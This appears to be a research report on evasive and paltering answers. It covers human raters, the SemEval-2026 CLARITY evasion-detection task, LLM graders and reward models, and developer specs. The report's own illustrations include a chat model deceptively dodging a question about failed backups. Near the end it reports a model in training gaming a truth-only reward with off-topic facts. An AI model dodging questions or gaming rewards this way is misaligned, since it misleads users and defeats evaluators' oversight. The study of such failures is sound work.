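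People who palter judge their own honesty more kindly than the people they mislead do. In an online negotiation between 98 pairs, buyers instructed to palter rated their own honesty at 5.0 out of 7, while the sellers, once they knew the facts, rated it at 2.8. In another experiment, 255 people imagined themselves as a seller who paltered, and the palter seemed worse to them when it responded to a direct question, although the paper's abstract presents this as the view of the people deceived.

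One of the paper's authors, Francesca Gino, has been accused of fabricating data in other work, which she denies. On Many Co-Authors, a site where her collaborators record who collected their data, three of the other four authors say she was not involved in collecting the data for any of these experiments, and the fourth doesn't know.

### People who rate chat replies

None of these experiments involved a chat model, so applying their results to people who rate chat model replies is an inference. The closest parallel is a rater who only has to pick the better of two replies. This task is more like judging how much you like a speaker than checking whether he answered, so we should expect such raters to miss some dodges, particularly fluent ones on the right topic. They may also prefer these dodges to a halting answer or to a reply that openly doesn't answer, such as "I can't see the logs".

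Unlike someone watching a debate, raters can usually reread the question, so they should forget it less often, except perhaps in a long conversation where the question is many turns back. But rereading helps only if they compare the question with the reply, and people who remembered the drugs question still gave normal ratings to the speaker who dodged it.

Paltering is harder to detect, because comparing the question with the reply may not reveal it. A rater who reads "The run started on time" and doesn't know that both backups failed is in the same position as the students before they learned the buyer's plans, and may rate the reply highly. Showing raters the logs would help, and so would asking users to rate the reply again after they find out what happened.

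Asking raters directly whether the reply answers the question should also help, since a similar instruction raised recall from 39% to 69% in the first debate experiment. It won't remove all disagreement. *Duluth at SemEval-2026 Task 6* (Syed and Pedersen, 2026) reports that annotators who sorted politicians' responses into clear replies, ambivalent ones and clear non-replies reached a kappa of only 0.65.

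Researchers could easily test this directly by showing people the backup question with two replies, a blunt "Only A" and a polished paragraph about the run starting on time. One group would simply choose the better reply, while another would write down which question each reply answers before choosing. If the second group chose "Only A" more often, that would be good evidence that people miss dodges when they are asked only which reply they prefer.

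## How well can software detect evasive answers?

People often miss fluent dodges, so software that could flag them would help. The best recent evidence on whether it can comes from CLARITY, one of the 2026 SemEval contests for language software, which teams entered that January. Given an interviewer's question to a US president and his reply, each program rated how clearly he had answered.

### From interviews to labelled pairs

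Interviewers often ask several questions at once, and a president may answer one and ignore the rest. If a user asked "Which backups completed, and did the run start on time?", the reply "The run started on time" would answer the second question but not the first. The researchers who built the dataset in 2024 therefore had ChatGPT split each exchange into single questions and pair each one with the relevant part of the reply. The exchanges came from 287 interview transcripts on the White House website, dating from 2006 to 2023.

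Three people with engineering backgrounds labelled the pairs after a political science expert trained them. They also checked ChatGPT's work against the transcripts. About 91% of its questions were accurate, but 7% did not appear in the transcript. The researchers added 31 deliberately misleading splits to check that the annotators were reading the transcripts. No annotator chose the misleading label more than 8% of the time.

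The released data contain 3,756 pairs, with 3,448 for training and 308 for development. The final test used another 237, for the total of 3,993 given in *CLaC at SemEval-2026 Task 6* (2026). The released data are repetitive. *Prompt-Based Clarity Evaluation and Topic Detection in Political Question Answering* (2026) reports that only 2,061 of the 3,756 pairs remained after removing duplicates, probably because questions split from one exchange share the same original text.

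Each pair has one of three clarity labels, which divide into nine evasion labels. The examples below use the question "Which of the two backups completed last night?", and the counts come from the original analysis of 3,445 pairs.

| Clarity label | Evasion label | Example | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear reply | Explicit | "Only A" | 1,051 |
| Ambivalent | Implicit | "You only need to rerun B" | 488 |
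| Ambivalent | General | "Most things went well" | 386 |
| Ambivalent | Partial | "B did not" | 79 |
| Ambivalent | Deflection | "Backups matter, so we bought a new disk" | 381 |
| Ambivalent | Dodging | "The office opens at nine" | 704 |
| Clear non-reply | Declining to answer | "I can't discuss that" | 145 |
| Clear non-reply | Claims ignorance | "I don't know" | 119 |
| Clear non-reply | Clarification | "Do you mean the office backups?" | 92 |

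All three annotators labelled a shared set of 317 pairs. Their kappa was 0.48 for the nine evasion labels, lower than the roughly 0.65 for the three clarity labels. They almost never confused a clear reply with a clear non-reply (0.97), so nearly all the disagreement was about what counts as ambivalent. Among the evasion labels, *SemEval-2026 Task 6* (Thomas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) reports especially low agreement on whether a reply was general or implicit (0.43), which means people often disagreed about whether a vague reply conveyed an answer.

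### Scores

A program can look better than it is by always choosing the most common label. Suppose that of 100 replies, 60 are ambivalent, 30 are clear replies and 10 are clear non-replies. A program that labels them all ambivalent is right 60% of the time, even though it can't tell the three kinds apart.

CLARITY instead uses macro-F1, which gives every label equal weight. For each label, precision is the share of the program's uses of that label that are correct, and recall is the share of replies with that true label that the program labels correctly. F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). In the example, the ambivalent label has a precision of 0.6 and a recall of 1, so its F1 is 0.75. The other two labels have an F1 of 0 because the program never uses them. Macro-F1 is the average of the three F1 scores, or 0.25.

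The organisers scored the nine evasion labels leniently. According to SemEval's *CLARITY* page, a program's label counts as correct if any one of the annotators chose it. The scores were still much lower than for three labels:

| Macro-F1 on the final test | Three labels | Nine labels |
|---|---|---|
| Best entry | 0.89 | 0.68 |
| Middle entry on the leaderboard | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| Best entry using only small fine-tuned models | 0.81 | 0.50 |

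There were 41 entries for three labels and 33 for nine. (One team's paper gives the three-label median as 0.72, but the 21st of the 41 scores on the leaderboard is 0.75.)

Thomas and colleagues write that no team beat their nine-label baseline of 0.68, from a fine-tuned Llama model. That comparison seems mistaken. In the original experiments, the model scored 0.68 on the three clarity labels when it worked them out from the nine, and about 0.55 on the nine labels themselves. Eight teams scored higher than 0.55, although on a different set of test pairs.

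### Prompting

The five best entries in the three-label task all relied on prompting, or giving a general-purpose language model written instructions without training it further. The winning team, TeleAI, first had its model pick out the open non-answers, which are refusals, claims of ignorance and requests for clarification. If the model was not confident about one of these, a second prompt asked it to reconsider all nine labels, using examples that showed the differences between easily confused labels. Another prompt sorted the remaining replies into the other six labels. The program then converted each evasion label into its clarity label.

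Tzouvaras, Skianis and Voulodimos (2026), in *CSE-UOI at SemEval-2026 Task 6*, also started with the nine labels. They had Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Flash each label every reply five times. Grok's five labels counted as five votes, and Gemini's most common label counted as four. A wrong evasion label can still lead to the right clarity label. For example, a model that mistakes a dodge for a deflection still labels the reply ambivalent. The clarity label was right in 58.5% of the models' evasion errors.

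Tzouvaras and colleagues then noticed that Gemini wrote longer responses about ambivalent replies. So they changed Gemini's vote to "ambivalent" whenever its response was not among the shortest quarter and Grok's five labels were not unanimous. This raised their score from 0.81 to 0.85, which put them third. The rule is awkward to apply to a single reply, because the shortest quarter depends on which other replies the program is judging.

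The second-placed system takes a different approach. Kawada (2026), in *AsymVerify at SemEval-2026 Task 6*, had GPT-5.2 choose one of the three clarity labels and state its confidence. A label with a confidence of at least 0.95 stood. Otherwise, the model checked it again with one of two narrower questions:

- If it had chosen "clear reply" or "clear non-reply", could reasonable readers interpret the reply in more than one way?
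- If it had chosen "ambivalent", did the first real sentence directly answer the question?

Kawada tested these checks separately on the 308 development pairs with another model, GLM-4.7. The checks raised macro-F1 from 0.56 to 0.73, while accuracy fell slightly, from 78% to 75%. The model had been overusing the label "ambivalent", which helps accuracy but not macro-F1. The first check was less reliable than the second and lowered the scores of two other models.

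Thomas and colleagues conclude that programs do better if they choose an evasion label first. TeleAI won with this method, but Kawada came second by choosing a clarity label directly, and *KCLarity at SemEval-2026 Task 6* (2026) reports that the two methods did about equally well. The leading entries also differed in their models, prompts and number of attempts, so the leaderboard can't show how much the labelling method mattered.

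### Fine-tuning

About 14 teams fine-tuned small language models such as RoBERTa on the labelled pairs. Most scored around 0.75 on three labels, which is respectable for models that take little compute to run, but they did badly on nine labels.

One reason may be the length of the replies. RoBERTa can process only 512 tokens at a time, and nearly half of the test pairs in the original experiments were longer than that. On those pairs, the small models that had to cut off the text did little better than chance. *SG-UniBuc-NLP at SemEval-2026 Task 6* (2026) describes a version of RoBERTa that processes long answers in chunks to avoid cutting them off.

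Fine-tuning worked well combined with prompting. The team that came second on the nine-label task trained RoBERTa to shortlist the five most likely labels, then had a larger model, Kimi-K2, choose among them. Training took less than 90 minutes on one rented graphics processor. Other teams had a large model write out its reasoning about many examples, then trained a smaller model on that reasoning. According to Thomas and colleagues, a 14-billion-parameter model trained this way could match much larger ones.

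Developers have released stronger models since the contest, so prompting would probably do better now. But disagreements between the annotators would still limit how high any score can go. Small differences between the entries mean little with only 237 test pairs. When Kawada compared two versions of his system on the 308 development pairs, the uncertainty in the difference was about six points of macro-F1 (0.06) either way, which is larger than TeleAI's four-point lead over second place.

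### What the programs get wrong

The final results from Tzouvaras and colleagues show where a good system makes its mistakes:

| Annotators' label | Program said clear reply | Program said ambivalent | Program said clear non-reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear reply (85) | 69 | 16 | 0 |
| Ambivalent (117) | 13 | 102 | 2 |
| Clear non-reply (35) | 0 | 6 | 29 |

The program never confused a clear reply with a clear non-reply. It mostly erred by confusing clear replies with ambivalent ones, a distinction people also disagreed on. On the development pairs, its error rate was 11% when the annotators were unanimous and 33% when only a majority agreed.

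In one of the errors Kawada describes, the model misclassified a textbook evasion. An interviewer asked George W. Bush whether he was still willing to follow a path that seemed to go against the will of the American people. He replied, "I am willing to follow a path that leads to victory". The model first labeled this ambivalent, then switched its label because the opening sentence looked like a direct answer. Bush had repeated the form of the question but replaced the difficult part, so in Bull's terms he answered a modified version of the question.

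In another case, a label counted as the model's error looks correct. The question was whether a scandal had damaged the Speaker of the House's credibility and his effectiveness in keeping control for his party. The reply began "No" and went on to praise the Speaker's statements. The annotators labeled it "ambivalent", and Kawada calls the "No" dismissive. But the "No" rules out one of the question's two possible answers, so the reply is a complete answer, even if the rest may be unconvincing.

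The three-label scores hide a more serious weakness. Someone checking whether a reply answers the question needs to distinguish an implicit answer from a dodge, but both count as ambivalent, so a program can confuse them without losing any marks. The accuracy of the two models on individual evasion labels gives a better idea of how well they can do this:

| Evasion label | Test pairs with this label | Grok | Gemini |
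|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit | 84 | 88% | 98% |
| Implicit | 23 | 52% | 57% |
| General | 19 | 63% | 58% |
| Partial | 23 | 9% | 26% |
| Dodging | 94 | 36% | 57% |
| Declining to answer | 20 | 65% | 70% |
| Claims ignorance | 10 | 100% | 80% |
| Clarification | 9 | 100% | 100% |

(Some pairs count toward two labels, because the annotators disagreed.)

Both models recognised explicit answers and admissions of ignorance well. They were much worse at identifying dodges, even though Tzouvaras and colleagues wrote in the prompt that the most common mistake was confusing dodges with implicit and general replies, and included examples of each.

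The annotators seem to have applied the labels differently in the second round, which may partly explain these results. They used "deflection" for 51 of the 308 development pairs but for none of the 237 test pairs. "Partial" became more common, and Grok's accuracy on it fell from 71% to 9%.

### Is an ambivalent reply a non-answer?

The CLARITY labels measure how clear a reply is, which is not quite the same as whether it answers the question. The designers chose clarity because they thought people would judge more objectively whether a reply has one interpretation or several than whether it is a valid answer. This is reasonable for studying politicians, but it misclassifies several kinds of answer for our purposes.

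Implicit replies are the most common kind of ambivalent reply, at about a quarter of the total. One of the designers' examples is "What else is there to do?" in reply to "Are you going to watch television?" Given what both speakers know, this means yes, so it is a complete answer under the definitions of Roberts and of Groenendijk and Stokhof. Another is "The children were in your room this morning" in reply to "Have you seen my chocolates?" This hints at who took the chocolates but leaves open whether the speaker has seen them. The "implicit" label covers both replies, although only the first answers the question.

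A program also needs background knowledge to recognise an implicit answer. The designers give the example of someone who is asked whether the Federal Reserve made the right move and replies, "I think Bernanke is doing a great job". Without the information that Bernanke chaired the Federal Reserve, a model would classify this as a change of subject. In their experiments, every fine-tuned Llama and Falcon model did better on pairs that didn't name a person.

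"Partial" doesn't match the formal definition of a partial answer either. The designers' example is "The directing was great" in reply to "Did you enjoy the film?" This is evidence that the speaker enjoyed the film, but it rules out neither yes nor no.

Replies that correct a false assumption also count as ambivalent. The designers say that "The earth is not flat" would get this label as a reply to "Why is the earth flat?", because it doesn't give the requested reason. A chat model trained to avoid ambivalent replies could therefore learn to go along with a user's mistakes.

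"I don't know" and "No comment" both count as clear non-replies. The label is correct, since neither answers the question, but it doesn't show whether the speaker knew the answer. An honest "I don't know", like "I can't see the logs", may still be the best reply available.

For checking chat replies, it would make more sense to group the nine labels differently. Explicit replies, and implicit replies that settle the question, would count as answers. Dodging, deflection and most general replies would count as leaving it unsettled, and the three kinds of openly not answering would stay separate. The contest didn't require anyone to optimise for this grouping, and the accuracy figures above suggest that it would be harder than the official one.

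### Indirect answers, parliaments and earnings calls

Indirect replies more often count as answers in Circa, a dataset that Annie Louis, Dan Roth and Filip Radlinski released in 2020. It contains 34,268 yes/no questions with indirect answers, each labeled with its meaning, such as yes, no or "it depends". Their models, based on the small language model BERT, sorted answers into four categories with 82% to 88% accuracy. Paid participants wrote the answers and had no reason to be evasive, so a program trained on Circa might too often interpret a politician's dodge as a "yes". A program trained on CLARITY might instead miss the "yes" in a sincere but indirect answer.

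In a 2026 *Political Analysis* paper, R. Michael Alvarez and Jacob Morrier developed a way to measure the relevance of parliamentary answers without human labels. They scored each answer from the Canadian House of Commons by how easily a language model, given the question, could pick it out from a random set of answers. Most answers were at least moderately relevant by this measure. It would detect a complete change of subject, but an evasive answer on the right topic could score well. For example, "The run started on time" would be easy to match with a question about last night's backups, even if it didn't answer the question.

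EvasionBench covers companies' answers to financial questions of the kind analysts ask on earnings calls. Its description, copied on GitCode, gives "We expect it to be 32%" as a direct answer to "What is the expected margin for Q4?" Of its 16,726 answers, 52.3% are direct, 44.0% are intermediate and 3.7% are fully evasive. A language model assigned these labels, so the percentages depend on how well that model recognises evasion. We also can't use them to judge whether executives are more forthcoming than presidents, because the labels differ from CLARITY's.

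### From politicians to chat models

The CLARITY results are all for politicians' answers, and neither Kawada nor Tzouvaras and colleagues report a test on chat replies. *Prompt-Based Clarity Evaluation and Topic Detection in Political Question Answering* starts from the problem of judging what language models write, but it also tests its method on presidents' answers. So it is still unclear how well these detectors would work on chat replies.

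The nearest evidence is about other political exchanges. CLARITY's fine-tuned Llama model got 81% to 85% of the labels right on an earlier dataset that includes answers from congressional hearings. The test covered only answers that had a single agreed label, which are likely to be the easy ones.

Some rules that work for presidents would probably fail on chat models. Kawada's second check does not upgrade a reply that begins with a preamble such as "Well" or "Look", because politicians often use these to avoid a question. Chat models may open with a polite preamble and then answer in full. These programs also assess each question-and-answer pair separately, while a chat model's reply may depend on something the user said ten turns earlier.

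A detector with the same error rates would be less useful if dodges were rarer. About 59% of the presidents' replies were ambivalent. Suppose the figure for a chat model were 5%, and the rest of its replies were clear. Out of 1,000 replies, the program from Tzouvaras and colleagues would correctly flag about 44 of the 50 ambivalent ones and wrongly flag about 179 of the 950 clear ones, so only about one flag in five would be right. The flags could still save time for someone looking for dodges to read, but they would be a poor basis for penalising replies automatically.

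## How do graders decide whether a chat model has answered?

CLARITY's programs label politicians' answers, but developers of chat models need to grade chat replies, often thousands at a time. They usually have a language model do this by following written instructions. This grader can compare the reply with a reference answer, identify which question the reply answers, check separately that the reply does what the user asked, or pick the best of several replies. Each method defines answering slightly differently, and each can misjudge a reply to "Which of the two backups completed last night?"

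### Matching a reference answer

OpenAI's SimpleQA is a set of 4,326 short factual questions, each with one reference answer. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, had ChatGPT compare each reply with the reference and choose one of three grades:

- **Correct:** the reply contains the whole reference answer and does not contradict it.
- **Incorrect:** the reply contradicts the reference answer, even tentatively.
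- **Not attempted:** the reply does not give the whole reference answer, but does not contradict it either.

Suppose the reference answer is "Only A" and a model dodges the question by replying "The run started on time". This reply neither gives nor contradicts the reference answer, so the grade is "not attempted". "B did not" and "I can't see the logs" get the same grade. Any scoring rule that is lenient towards admissions of ignorance will therefore be just as lenient towards dodges.

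This also makes published scores harder to interpret. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) cut the set to 1,000 questions and revised the grading prompt. Claude Opus 4 made no attempt on 64.5% of the questions, and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 1.1%. The grade alone doesn't show how many of Claude's replies admitted ignorance and how many evaded the question.

The grading prompts handle incomplete lists more carefully. In one example, the question is what Barack Obama's children are named. The reply "Malia" is graded "incorrect", but a reply that names Malia and says it is unsure about the other child is graded "not attempted". This makes sense because "Malia" alone suggests that there are no other children. Similarly, if both backups completed, the reply "A" picks the wrong cell of the partition, while "A completed, but I don't know about B" leaves two cells open.

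SimpleQA avoids some hard cases by restricting how its questions are worded. Its question writers could not ask where Barack and Michelle Obama met, because "Chicago" and the name of a law firm would both be good answers, so they had to ask which city or which company. Users of chat models don't follow such rules, so a grader that works well on SimpleQA may do worse on their questions.

Wei and colleagues read 300 graded replies and disagreed with the grader on only two. To find harder cases, Haas and colleagues had the grader judge each reply ten times, with a setting that made its output more random, and read the replies whose grades varied most. Many were approximate numbers, soft refusals, or correct answers with extra information. In one example, the question was how many years a character in the TV show *Severance* had worked in his department. The reference answer was seven, and the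 reply said the show gives no exact number but he had been there for a very long time.

### Extra detail and precision

The revised prompt tells the grader to consider only the part of the reply that directly answers the question. "Only A, and the run started late" would therefore be graded correct even if the run had started on time. This keeps the grade focused on the answer, but filler claims and false additions don't lower the grade unless they contradict the reference.

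For questions about numbers, the graders also need to know how close a reply must be to the reference. The original prompt required replies to be correct to the last significant figure of the reference. When the reference was "120k" citations, the replies "115k" and "124k" both passed. But when the reference was 2,111,578 visitors to Edinburgh Castle in 2018, the grader rejected 2,111,532, which is only 46 too low.

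Haas and colleagues gave each numerical answer an acceptable range instead. Small counts must be exact, medium-sized quantities can be off by about 1%, and very large ones by about 5%. For the castle, any number from 2,006,000 to 2,217,157 passes. The range merges many cells of the partition into one, which in effect replaces the question with a coarser one. This is generous for a question that asked for the "exact number", but the coarser question is probably closer to what most people would want to know.

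The prompts also allow a reply to identify something in more than one way. When the question is which episode of *Grey's Anatomy* shows a wedding, the grader should accept either the season and episode number or the title. Similarly, in the card game, we could identify the winning card by its position or its suit. Both replies name the right episode, but only the number helps a viewer whose box set doesn't list the titles.

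Other researchers have written versions of the three-grade prompt that define the grades differently. *Cortex* (2026) uses a shorter prompt that counts an incomplete reply as incorrect. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) uses one that counts any attempt as incorrect if it does not match, imply or cover the reference answer. The table shows the grades that result from applying the three sets of instructions literally, assuming that the run started on time.

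| Reply | Haas and colleagues | *Cortex* | *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Only A" | correct | correct | correct |
| "Only A, and the run started late" | correct | incorrect | correct |
| "B did not" | not attempted | incorrect | incorrect |
| "The run started on time" | not attempted | probably incorrect | incorrect |
| "I can't see the logs" | not attempted | not attempted | not attempted |

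The two newer prompts improve on the older one by grading evasions separately from honest admissions of not knowing. But they give a true partial answer, such as "B did not", the same grade as a false answer, such as "Only B". None of the three prompts has a separate grade for true replies that leave the question open.

### Rebuilding the question from the reply

RAGAS is a toolkit for testing systems that look up documents before they reply. One of its scores, answer relevance, needs no reference answer. *Ragas* (2023) calls an answer relevant if it directly addresses the question, whether or not it is true, and calculates the score as follows:

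1. A language model receives the reply and writes several questions that it could be answering.
2. Another model converts each of these questions, and the user's original question, into an embedding. This is a list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings usually get similar lists.
3. The program calculates the cosine similarity between the original question and each rebuilt one. Identical questions score 1, and unrelated ones score much lower.
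4. The program averages these similarities.

If *q* is the original question and *q*₁ to *q*ₙ are the rebuilt ones, the score is

(sim(*q*, *q*₁) + … + sim(*q*, *q*ₙ)) / *n*.

Like the five-step test, RAGAS infers which question the reply answers. It then measures how similar that question is to the user's question, while the five-step test checks which answers remain possible. Two questions can be very similar even if answering one tells us nothing about the other.

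For example, if the user asks "Did A complete?" and the model replies "Backup B completed last night", the question rebuilt from the reply will closely resemble the original, because "Did A complete?" and "Did B complete?" differ by one letter. The reply will probably score well even though it is about the wrong backup. "Both backups ran last night" would probably also score well, because it suggests the question "Which backups ran last night?", but it doesn't answer the user's question either, since a backup can run without completing.

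Good answers can also score badly. "Only A" is a complete answer, but a model given only those two words can't tell what they are about and might write a question about exam grades. The reply about the power cut in the server room would lead the model to write a question about when the power was out. That question looks quite different from the user's, even though the reply can answer the user's question.

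Giving the model the whole conversation would help it interpret short replies, but it might then copy the user's question. Ko and colleagues had a similar problem when their program copied details from the answer into the question.

The score has one advantage over SimpleQA's grades: it penalises redundancy. The reply "Only A, and the run started on time" should produce some questions about the start time, which will lower the average. Researchers still use the method, and *ragR* (2026), a toolkit for the programming language R, includes its own version.

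### Checking that the reply addresses the request

Reference answers work best for questions like "Who was the US president in 1995?", which *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) gives as an example of a fact that will not change. Many requests, such as summarising a contract, have no single correct answer. A grader can still check each statement in the summary against the contract, but a model could then score well by saying very little, since every extra statement adds a chance of error.

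Google's FACTS Grounding benchmark tests replies based on a supplied document. In an eligibility check, grading models disqualify any reply that doesn't adequately fulfil the user's request. They also check whether the document supports what the reply says, and a reply has to pass both checks. Using two checks separates answering from accuracy, which a single quality score would not do.

Suppose a user supplies last night's log and asks which backups completed, and the model replies, "The run started on time." The log fully supports this reply, so it can fail only on the eligibility check. It will pass if the grader takes fulfilling the request to mean discussing last night's backups, but not if the grader takes it to mean telling the user which backups completed.

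Partial answers are harder to grade because the check has only two outcomes. Failing "B did not" scores it the same as a dodge, and passing it scores it the same as the complete answer "Only A". Recording whether the reply settles the question completely, partly or not at all would be more informative. A separate check is still worth having, because some graders have given credit to replies with almost no content.

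### Choosing the better reply

A grader that compares replies doesn't have to decide whether any of them answers the question. We can see this from the usual formula for training a reward model. If the model gives two replies the scores *r*₁ and *r*₂, the predicted probability that people prefer the first is

exp(*r*₁) / (exp(*r*₁) + exp(*r*₂)).

The probability that one reply is preferred over another depends only on the difference between their scores. Scores of 3 and 1 give the first reply a probability of 88%, and so do scores of 13 and 11. No particular score therefore means "this reply answers the question", and if a chat model produces two replies that both dodge it, one of them still gets the higher score.

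Graders can also choose a polished reply that answers a similar question over "Only A", much as viewers of the mock debate often failed to notice when a fluent speaker dodged the question. Zeng, Yu and colleagues tested graders on this problem in *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following* (2023), using a benchmark called LLMBar. It has 419 pairs of replies, including 134 "neighbor" pairs.

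Each neighbor pair was built from an instruction and another from the same collection that was similar, but not too similar. A weak model replied to the original instruction. The competing reply was written for the similar instruction, usually by a stronger model. In our example, the weak model's reply might be "Only A", and the competing reply might be a well-organised guide to checking whether a backup has completed.

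Zeng and colleagues then ran four ChatGPT-based graders on each pair, with the replies in both orders, and discarded the pairs that these graders mostly got right. They checked the remaining pairs by hand. GPT-4, the strongest grader they tested, chose correctly as follows:

| Instructions to GPT-4 | Correct on neighbor pairs |
|---|---|
| Choose the better reply | 64.2% |
| The same, with general rules such as putting the instruction first | 78.7% |
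| With the rules, and reasoning before choosing | 75.0% |
| With the rules, after writing its own criteria and its own reply | 85.4% |

Random guessing would score 50%. On a more ordinary set of 100 pairs, GPT-4 chose correctly 93.5% of the time with the simplest instructions, so it struggled specifically with attractive replies that didn't follow the instruction. In the best method, GPT-4 writes its own reply before it chooses, which partly makes up for the lack of a reference answer.

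These figures don't show how often graders go wrong in ordinary use, because Zeng and colleagues deliberately kept the pairs that had fooled ChatGPT. GPT-4 is also long out of date. But LLMBar can still be difficult for newer graders. Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, found that the majority vote of five language models was wrong on about 37% of LLMBar's items. GPT-4's results with the simplest instructions work out to about 24% wrong across the whole benchmark, so voting did not make up for using weaker graders. Ba and colleagues warn that models trained on similar material can agree for the same wrong reason. Five graders could all prefer a polished reply that dodges the question, so their agreement is weak evidence that the reply answers it.

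### Why do some graders do so much better?

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) includes a similar test called Focus. For each of 495 prompts, the grader has to pick the one reply to the original prompt from a set of four, so random guessing would score 25%. The other three are replies to versions of the prompt whose wording a language model had slightly changed, and they don't fit the original. The table also gives each grader's score on a set of mathematics problems from the same benchmark.

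| Grader | Type | Focus | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | reward model | 98.4% | 77.6% |
| LMUnit-llama3.1-70b | language model | 97.0% | 71.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | language model | 92.1% | 75.0% |
| Claude Opus 4 | language model | 86.2% | 74.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | language model | 84.1% | 85.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | language model | 80.5% | 89.8% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 18 points below the top reward model on Focus, but it was the best of these graders at mathematics, so the gap is not due to a general weakness. Language models can do well on Focus, since LMUnit came close to the top.

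One possible explanation is that general-purpose models give too much weight to qualities other than fitting the prompt. More recent results partly support this. *Beyond Rubrics* (Yue, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used 100 examples from each part of the benchmark to write reusable guidance on comparing replies, then tested graders on the remaining examples. On Focus, the guidance raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash's score from 88.6% to 92.3% and that of the much smaller Qwen3-4B from 74.8% to 85.1%. The models themselves did not change, so they must already have been able to recognise more misfits than they had been rejecting. The content of the guidance also mattered, since a simpler version lowered Qwen3-4B's score to 72.4%.

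The test itself may account for some of the gap. Malik and colleagues manually checked their method of producing the unsuitable replies, but not every example. A reply to a slightly changed prompt might still be a good reply to the original, so a grader could lose marks for a reasonable choice. If a reward model scored 98.4% by judging whether replies fit, there can't be many such cases, but it might have relied on some other difference between the two kinds of reply, such as their style. We would need to test the same graders on dodges from real conversations to find out.

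### Changing the wording of the instructions

Language models used as graders can also change their verdicts when someone rewords the instructions. Subasic, Levert and colleagues studied this problem on a large scale in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (October 2026). They took grading prompts for qualities such as correctness and clarity, wrote four new versions of each, and gave all five versions to five language models.

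When the wording of the instructions stayed the same, repeated verdicts agreed almost perfectly, with a kappa of 0.89. Across different wordings, the average kappa fell to 0.40 in the paper's main table, though its text gives 0.24. People who followed the same reworded instructions reached 0.80. The wording could also change which chat model ranked first. On one set of questions, GPT-4o ranked anywhere from first to third for correctness, and Qwen3.6-Plus from first to fourth.

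None of their five prompts about relevance asks whether the reply answers the question. Four ask, respectively, whether the reply is relevant to the conversation, appropriately addresses or relates to it, has a logical connection to it, and is on topic. The fifth tells the model to classify the reply as relevant or not. A reply such as "The run started on time" is on topic but doesn't address the question. The published results give no separate figure for these five prompts.

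So a grader may give different verdicts under different wordings because the prompts set different criteria, not because it is inconsistent. This also affects the lowest scores in the study. One prompt for rating overall quality on a ten-point scale includes whether the reply fully addresses the question, while another includes clarity, usefulness and appropriateness. A clear, polite reply that dodges the question should score lower on the first than on the second. Human reviewers rated the study's prompts as largely equivalent, but a difference that seems minor in general can matter a great deal when a reply dodges the question.

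Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, found that rewording had a much smaller effect on relevance judgments. They asked 25 graders which of two passages better answered a query, and measured how much more often the verdict changed with new wording than with the same wording repeated. Rewording reduced agreement by 3.4 percentage points, the smallest effect among their four tasks. The largest was 18.1 points, for rating the coherence of a summary.

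The task was probably easier, however, because one passage was fully relevant and human assessors had rejected the other as irrelevant. Bellibatlu and colleagues left out partly relevant passages, which most resemble dodges and partial answers. Verdicts on borderline cases do seem less stable. In a small test on ten questions, *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that changing the wording reversed the majority verdict on several of them, and verdicts tended to vary most on borderline questions.

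One remedy is to use several wordings and keep only the verdicts that more than half of them produce. Subasic and colleagues found that this brought the grades closer to human ratings than a simple average did. But some of the improvement may come from dropping the items on which the wordings disagree, which are likely to include many replies that dodge the question.

Asking the grader a more precise question than "Is the reply relevant?", which lets it decide what relevance is, would also help. "Which possible answers to the user's question does the reply rule out?" leaves less room for interpretation, and a person can check the grader's answer more easily.

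## How does training affect whether chat models answer?

Graders' verdicts change a chat model only when developers train it on them, and developers must first decide how the model should behave. OpenAI and Anthropic both publish long documents describing the behavior they want.

### What developers ask for

OpenAI and Anthropic both want their models to look past the literal wording of a request. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says a model should follow "the letter and spirit" of the instructions that take priority. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) asks Claude to interpret instructions "neither too literally nor too liberally". Suppose a user who wants to restore a file asks, "Did backup A complete?" A bare "Yes" would be too literal if the model knew that the disk holding A had since failed, and a guide to backup software would be too liberal.

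Anthropic wants Claude to be "diplomatically honest, but not dishonestly diplomatic", and generally not to be vague on purpose. It also forbids Claude from creating false impressions with technically true statements, which would rule out Bronston's reply about his company's bank account. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) has a similar rule against deliberately withholding information that would change the user's understanding.

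These rules are about honesty, so they cover only some replies that don't answer the question. If a model has read in the logs that both backups failed and replies "The run started on time" to hide this, it breaks both companies' rules. The same reply is unhelpful but not dishonest if the model simply misunderstood the question.

OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) describe a February update that made one model put the most important information first more reliably, and a March update that cut unnecessary caveats and "dead ends". The notes give no measurements, and OpenAI says such problems don't always show up in benchmarks.

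Both companies also want a model to be open about declining. Anthropic points out that a reply can decline explicitly without being vague. OpenAI changed its guidance on refusals in September 2025 to make them more transparent, and in August 2026 it added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". Both companies seem to want replies like "I can't see the logs".

These documents describe how developers want their models to behave, but the models don't always behave that way. On its alignment blog, OpenAI reports that its later GPT-5 models scored in the "mid-to-high 80s" for overall compliance with the Model Spec. That score covers behavior from safety to honesty, so it doesn't measure how often the models answer the question.

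### When truth is the only reward

Rewarding a model only for true statements can lead it away from the question. In an early experiment at Meta, researchers asked a model in training, "Who is Leon Wildes?" It replied that he was an immigration attorney, said it had few details about his work, and then gave many correct facts about immigration law. The reply scored well because it was detailed and accurate, but hardly any of it was about him.

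Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, designed a reward to prevent this. They use a program called VeriScore, which splits a reply into claims that can be checked and searches the web for evidence on each one. If it finds support for *F* of the *T* claims, the reply's factual precision is *F*/*T*. The reward for a reply is

*F* / (*T* + 1) + *λ* log(1 + *F*) + *μW*.

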